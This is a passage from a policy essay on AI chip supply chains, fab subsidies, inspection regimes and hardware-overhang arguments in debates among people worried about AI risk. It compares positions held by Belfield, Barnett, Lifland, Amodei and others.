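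Barnett acknowledges part of this problem, saying that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible and could increase the pressure to build more advanced AI. Losing Taiwan's plants would slow AI for a while, which some people who worry about AI risk might welcome. But it would also leave the world relying on chips already sold, which are the hardest to track.

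The remaining objection is that excluded countries will build their own supply chains. Ball thinks US export controls have worked reasonably well so far. But he considers an independent Chinese chip industry inevitable, and says that once it exists, compute governance will no longer be a viable foreign policy tool. Belfield accepts that a non-proliferation agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic production, but replies that existing controls already encourage both. The controls seem to have delayed China more than they have helped it, though Ball may be right about the long run.

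Ball's conclusion is about denying chips to a rival, but two rivals that make their own chips can still agree to inspect each other's plants. The United States and the Soviet Union built their missiles independently, yet a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants. Inspectors could watch the gates, weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes x-ray them.

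Chips would be harder to check, because an inspector can't tell what a chip does by weighing the lorry that carries it. The draft treaty suggests recognising AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This test would miss many Chinese chips, since Epoch AI estimates that half of the AI chips Huawei is making in 2026 have no HBM.

### Sites, firms, countries and equipment makers

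Whether resilience and governance conflict depends on how one measures concentration. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) measures business ties between companies and finds that hardware and compute are the most concentrated part of the AI industry. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.054 out of a maximum of 1, equivalent to 19 companies with equal shares. Akimitsu's index for advanced packaging is equivalent to only 1.2 such companies. The figures differ so much because the first is based on ties across a whole sector, while the second is based on market shares in a single step of the supply chain.

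Four counts matter for governance:

- The number of **sites** determines how many plants inspectors have to watch.
- The number of **firms** determines how many order books they have to check, and how many manufacturers a suspicious buyer can try.
- The number of **countries** determines how many governments have to cooperate.
- The number of **equipment makers** determines how easily a country that breaks an agreement can build more fabs.

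The table shows how several projects would change these counts for the logic dies in AI chips. The last row compares a fully independent Chinese industry with a world in which China imports its AI chips.

| Project | Sites | Firms | Countries | Equipment makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | more | no change | adds the US | no change |
| TSMC's second Arizona campus | more | no change | no change | no change |
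| Rapidus in Japan, if it succeeds | more | one more | adds Japan | no change |
| Independent Chinese supply chain | more | more | adds China | more |

TSMC dedicated its second Arizona campus, South Campus, when it broke ground on its fifth fab in the state, according to GeekRadar. TSMC will run the campus under the same American laws as its other Arizona fabs. The customers will probably be the same too, since AMD (2026) reports that its chief executive, Lisa Su, joined TSMC for the groundbreaking. When the first tools arrived in Arizona in 2022, TSMC named long-time suppliers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, and nothing suggests that the new campus will use different ones. If inspectors already had access to the other Arizona fabs, they would mainly need more staff to cover South Campus.

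Monitoring chip production might not take very many inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 facilities. The OECD's data includes roughly 125 fabs that can make advanced logic, DRAM or flash memory, most of which make no parts for AI chips. Even if inspectors monitored all of them, they would have less than a fifth as many sites as the IAEA, not counting packaging plants. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Keeping 20 at each of these fabs would take about 2,500 people, which the industry could afford, since TSMC alone is investing over $60 billion this year.

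More sites can also mean more shipments in which chips could go missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that firms document every transfer and every period of storage along the supply chain. Onshoring could make this slightly easier, because once Arizona has its own packaging plants, dies made there will no longer have to cross the Pacific for packaging.

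Rapidus would make governance a little harder, because a designer that TSMC turned away could try to order from it instead. But Japan is one of Belfield's five producer countries, and Rapidus will need ASML's machines to make 2 nm chips, so it will remain subject to Dutch export rules. This dependence on a shared supplier is useful for governance, although it is normally a weakness in a supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* points out that a second chip designer adds little resilience if both designers use the same foundry, packaging line or memory supplier.

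An independent Chinese supply chain would be much harder to govern, even if it were small. Huawei's expected output in 2026 has the computing power of about 880,000 H100s:

880,000 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 9

That is enough for nearly nine clusters of the larger size Barnett mentions, so a worldwide limit on training could not work without China's cooperation.

Without that cooperation, other governments could use only some of the possible controls on chip manufacturing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists several that would work from outside a country, such as watching for the construction of new fabs, restricting EUV machines and silicon wafers, and using satellite images to confirm that a fab has shut. Others need access to the plant, such as checking that it makes only approved chip designs or stays under a production cap.

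China's supply chain is not yet independent, because its advanced production lines still need foreign tools. Only a few companies make these tools, which is especially useful for governing AI. A country that left an agreement on AI could keep its existing fabs running for a while, but it would struggle to add leading-edge ones. Onshoring does not weaken this leverage, because subsidised fabs in America, Japan and Europe all buy from the same toolmakers.

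### Three ways to arrange production

We can compare three simplified worlds. In the first, Taiwan makes all the logic dies for AI chips and does all the advanced packaging. In the second, it does a third of each, and the United States, Japan and South Korea do the rest. The third is the same as the second, except that China also has its own complete supply chain. The plant numbers are rough guesses. For comparison, TSMC plans 12 plants in Arizona alone.

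| | All in Taiwan | Spread among allies | Rival blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output left if Taiwan is cut off | almost none | about two-thirds | two-thirds of the allies' output, and all of China's |
| Plants to inspect | 10–20 | 30–50 | 40–80, some perhaps hidden |
| Governments that must admit inspectors | 1 | 4 | 5, including China |

Inspecting HBM plants as well would add sites in every case, and would require inspections in South Korea, Japan and Singapore even if Taiwan did everything else.

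Moving from the first world to the second brings a lot of protection at a modest cost to governance. Suppose, with invented odds, that each friendly government has a 95% chance of admitting inspectors and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them agree is:

- 95% with one government
- 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% with four
- 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% with eight

If China has a 50% chance of agreeing, adding it to the four allies lowers the chance that all of them agree from 81% to 41%. Adding one reluctant rival therefore lowers the chance more than adding four allies does. Governments don't decide independently, and allies often follow the United States, so adding allies probably lowers it even less than this suggests.

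The United States might itself refuse international inspections. Barnett notes that major powers may find intrusive verification politically unacceptable. Taiwan relies on American support, so it would find it hard to turn away inspectors whom Washington wanted to send. An international inspector might therefore have more trouble getting into a fab in Arizona than one in Tainan, even though American officials would find the Arizona fab easier to enter. However, Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China would probably object to its signing a treaty as a state.

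The world of rival blocs is less resilient than its two separate supply chains make it look, because the allies could not count on buying Chinese chips in a crisis over Taiwan. China would be better protected, but the allies would be no safer than in the second world and would have lost the ability to deny China chips. China would also have less reason to join an agreement, because the draft treaty rewards its members with access to AI chips, which is worth little to a country that makes enough of its own.

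Spare capacity creates a more direct conflict, even among allies. Suppose n countries have equal chipmaking capacity and want to meet all demand after losing any one of them. The capacity they need is:

total capacity = normal demand × n ÷ (n − 1)

For chip supply to meet normal world demand after any one country stops producing, two equal producers need a combined capacity of 200% of that demand, three need 150% and five need 125%. The draft treaty, by contrast, would let its executive council limit annual chip production, because a country with excess capacity could leave the agreement and quickly build up a large stock of chips. That country could make as many chips as the whole world normally uses if it were one of two producers, but only a quarter as many if it were one of five.

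Governments could use spare chipmaking capacity kept for emergencies to break an agreement limiting chip production. Spreading that capacity among more allies leaves each of them less able to do so. The problem is theoretical for now, because AI companies buy every chip they can get and no leading-edge fab has a reason to stand idle. It would become practical if governments paid for many more fabs and then agreed to limit production.

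## Should people worried about AI risk support chip industrial policy?

Many people who worry about AI risk want governments to be able to slow AI development, but they disagree about whether new fabs would help. Some think more chips would bring dangerous AI sooner. Others want democracies to make more of the chips, and some would accept subsidies that came with safety requirements. Still others think fabs matter too little to be worth the effort. A single subsidised fab would probably bring dangerous AI forward by less than a month, so the better arguments on both sides are about who controls the chips.

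### The debate in 2023

In early 2023, about six months after President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, members of the effective altruism movement were debating whether it was bad news. One worried that the money would help American developers such as OpenAI overcome a shortage of computing power, and that Britain and the European Union were starting their own chip programmes.

Another thought the act was mostly good because, if more of the supply chain ran through places willing to regulate AI, anyone avoiding the rules would need years to build another supply chain. A sceptic asked why America and Europe would be more willing to regulate than East Asia, when China already seemed stricter about chatbots. The reply was that Western governments leave many social harms unregulated but have long controlled weapons exports, so they would act on the dangers that mattered most.

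That prediction was about half right. The United States has kept tightening its chip controls, but mainly to hold China back. It also didn't need fabs in Arizona to do so, because the foreign direct product rule already covered chips from Taiwan.

### Four positions

The current case against subsidies has to be inferred, because the people who most want to slow AI write mainly about other policies. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. The group thinks many years of slowdown are probably necessary to make the risks very small. Anyone who believes this has little reason to pay for more chips. But Lifland doesn't discuss fab subsidies, and some of his colleagues would rather limit what companies do with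 their chips than how many they have.

One argument for allied production is that it keeps an unregulated rival from taking the lead. CNAS comes closest to this position, since it wants allies to build a resilient chip supply together and counts every chip sold to China as one fewer for democracies, but it is more concerned with American leadership than with AI escaping human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about both. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

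The other claim, that allied production makes a war over Taiwan less likely, is also a reconstruction. It conflicts with the "silicon shield" view, and the effect on deterrence is too uncertain to be the main reason for a subsidy.

Belfield best represents conditional support, though he writes about access to chips, not factory grants. Under his plan, only developers that submitted to oversight could build up enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. Governments would first give each chip a unique identity and register it, then later add custody records, random audits and on-chip security features. Applied to subsidies, his idea would mean funding a fab only if its owner registered every AI die made there.

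Some duties fit a factory grant better than others. Registration fits well because the manufacturer already knows what it makes. Belfield also wants AI companies to protect their models from theft, but a contract with TSMC can't make OpenAI improve its security.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that security and oversight would be enough. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he argues that human security measures would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself. On that view, a registry is worth having mainly if governments use it to stop dangerous training runs.

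The argument that fabs come too late is inferred from forecasts. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that many experts thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was plausible within two years, and concluded that governments should urgently prepare to coordinate. But a logic fab ordered in the United States now would probably not reach volume production until 2030 or 2031, so anyone who shares that timeline would do more good by campaigning for other policies.

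### How much sooner would dangerous AI arrive?

A common way to account for better methods as well as more chips is:

effective compute = computing power × efficiency of methods

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the low figure is right and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year.

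Now suppose a subsidised fab raises the world's AI compute by 15%. That is roughly what TSMC's second Arizona fab could add in 2028 if nobody would have built it otherwise, all its wafers went to AI chips, and packaging and HBM kept up. The time gained is:

12 months × log 1.15 ÷ log 7.5 ≈ 0.8 months

So with the fab, AI would reach each level of capability about 25 days sooner, or ten days sooner if methods improved 60-fold a year. The effect is probably even smaller, because companies would have built much of this capacity to meet AI demand without subsidies.

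An opponent of faster AI could offset the effect of a whole fab by persuading companies to wait briefly before using new models for AI research. Amodei has said that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the next one. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

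Opponents have a stronger argument against expanding chip production as a whole. If the world stopped adding AI compute and methods still improved threefold a year, the progress normally made in a year would take about 22 months. That is a good argument for an international limit on chip production but a poor one for opposing a particular grant to TSMC or Micron.

### Who would get the extra chips?

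The calculation assumes that frontier research gets its usual share of any new chips. According to CNAS, AI companies that run short of compute have to limit their customers, raise prices, offer a worse product, train smaller models or cut research. Anthropic responded to a shortage partly by tightening customers' usage limits at busy hours. If customers bear most of a shortage, they should also get much of the benefit when it eases, and frontier research would speed up by less than the total suggests.

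That is only partly reassuring, because customers' payments help fund the next model. Once models can do AI research, a company could also move chips from serving customers to running automated researchers, without buying more chips. Barnett notes that a model that takes thousands of processors to train may need only a few to run, and that a model able to do AI research could improve AI methods quickly just by running.

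Scarcity also hurts researchers outside the companies, including those who study safety. Congress approved $30 million for 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to compute. The big cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion that year, roughly 23,000 times as much. CNAS wants Congress to spend much more on the programme. For someone worried about AI risk, expanding it looks like a better use of public money than another fab grant, because the government could reserve some of the compute for safety research.

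### The hardware overhang argument

A hardware overhang is a stock of chips that lets AI capability jump once methods improve or a restriction ends. People sometimes use the idea to argue that holding AI back is dangerous:

1. Capability depends on both chips and methods.
2. A limit on AI development may stop large training runs while researchers keep finding better methods and factories keep making chips.
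3. The limit eventually ends, perhaps because a government changes its mind or a rival breaks an agreement.
4. Developers then apply several years of better methods to a much larger stock of chips.
5. Capability jumps, and society has no time to learn from the systems it skipped.

How big the jump is depends on what continues during the limit. With the growth rates used above, a two-year limit on training would have these results:

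| What continues during the two years | Jump in effective compute afterwards |
|---|---|
| More chips and better methods | 2.5² × 3² ≈ 56-fold |
| Better methods only | 3² = 9-fold |
| More chips only | 2.5² ≈ 6-fold |
| Neither | none |

The argument is much stronger against a pause in training than against a shortage of chips. In a shortage, developers immediately apply each new method to the chips they have, so they don't accumulate unused methods, and there are no idle chips to switch on later. When new fabs open, their output rises over a year or more. Capability might then grow unusually fast for a while, but it would not jump 56-fold overnight.

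A shortage should also slow the improvement of methods, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

The overhang gives people who expect governments to restrict training later a reason to oppose subsidies now, because more fabs would mean more chips waiting when the restriction ended. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Domestic fabs would make this easier.

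Even a large overhang may be worth accepting to gain more time. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about serious misbehaviour from the weak models of the time. They can learn much more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Governments could also lift a limit in stages, so that developers do not use all the stored chips at once.

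That only works if the limit ends by choice. If it collapses because one country cheats, the others will probably use every chip they have. Barnett proposes also restricting research on better methods, at least for any slowdown lasting more than a few months. This would shrink the jump, but researchers are much harder to monitor than fabs.

### Would governments use their leverage for safety?

Supporters and conditional supporters both assume that a government with more control over chips would use it to make AI safer. So far, the US government has used its leverage mainly to slow China, protect American buyers' supply and collect duties, which offers little support for that assumption.

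Subsidies could reduce US leverage over chip buyers. CNAS argues that the shortage gives the United States more influence, because chips are valuable and buyers have few alternatives. If new fabs ended the shortage, a promise of access would be worth less, though the government could still refuse an export licence.

A more indirect argument is that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down without being overtaken. America and its allies would have a longer lead, and so more time to work on safety, if they had more chips and China had fewer. This helps only if they are willing to use the lead for safety, and Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports preparing for a slowdown, doubts that America would often be willing to use up all of it. Lifland thinks safety work needs years and the lead is far shorter than that, so he wants a deal with China.

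Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether an American lead in AI matters as much as Amodei believes. He agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why America should expect to keep control of an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant. The second question is harder for people worried about AI risk, because if nobody can control the most capable systems, helping a friendly country build them first doesn't remove the danger.

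### What the 2026 pacing proposals say about chips

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

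The letter doesn't mention chips. Chip registries and meters would count as such tools, so someone could sign the letter and still hold any view on subsidies. Dean Ball, who has called monitoring devices in AI chips a security hole, signed it after joining OpenAI.

Amodei followed with a three-step plan in September and proposals for legislation in November. The November essay has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None of them is about how many chips the world makes or where.

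Amodei wants to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs three chip bills: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act, which covers location verification. Amodei presents them as ways to restrain China rather than to increase chip supply elsewhere.

Chip supply matters more to a proposal from the AI Futures Project. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move compute from improving capabilities to serving customers and doing safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

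A cap on the share of compute gets looser as companies acquire more chips. In the proposal's example of a disclosure, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the amount used for this research would be back to its old level after:

12 months × log (64 ÷ 15) ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 19 months

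More fabs would shorten that time. The company could also return to 64% almost immediately if the cap ended, so the policy turns chips used to serve customers into an overhang. Larsen and Dean don't expect the cap to be enough by itself, and want governments to use the extra year to agree on something more durable.

### Amodei's commercial interest

Amodei also has money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slower progress. Rules holding every company to the same pace could help the leader stay ahead. Karpf's main concern is whether the industry should regulate itself, which would matter even if Amodei's fears were entirely sincere. A little under half of the signatures on the July letter also came from Anthropic employees.

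Anthropic's interests and Amodei's proposals on chips only partly match. The company is short of compute, so it would benefit from subsidies that increased supply, but his five principles don't include any. Export controls are a closer match, because they keep Chinese buyers from competing for chips and slow Anthropic's competitors. In July the company called for tighter controls, saying Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

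Amodei also prefers to block models that become too capable without matching safeguards, while Lifland prefers caps on research compute. Amodei's approach would suit a company that plans to buy many more chips. That doesn't make it wrong, since a company could be allowed to continue if it made its models safer. People with less to gain also support export controls. The AI Futures Project would also try to slow China down if negotiations failed.

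### Which policies each position favours

Few of these people have written about all five policies below, so most entries in the table are inferred from their reasoning. They come closest to agreeing on equipment controls, which limit new fabs in countries outside an agreement without adding chips anywhere.

| Policy | Opponents | Supporters of allied production | Conditional supporters | "Too small or too late" |
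|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic subsidies | Against: more chips, and a larger overhang if a pause comes | For: less dependence on Taiwan | Only if the fab registers its AI dies | Indifferent: new fabs open around 2030 |
| Packaging and HBM subsidies | Strongly against while these parts limit output | Strongly for: Arizona's dies are of little use in a blockade without packaging | Only with tracking, which suits packaging plants because they handle finished AI chips | Mostly indifferent: these plants also take years |
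| Tariffs | Little interest: they mostly send chips to other countries | Divided: they may attract fabs but make American compute dearer | For, if companies must accept safety duties to get relief | Indifferent: a 25% duty delays American buyers by two months at most if budgets are fixed |
| Conditions on awards | For, if the subsidies will happen anyway | For, if they don't drive manufacturers away | Strongly for: this is their reason to accept subsidies | Mildly for, if they cover plants already running |
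| Equipment controls | For: fewer new fabs | For: they slow China | For: they make it harder to build fabs that inspectors can't enter | The most useful of the five, because they affect fabs already under construction |
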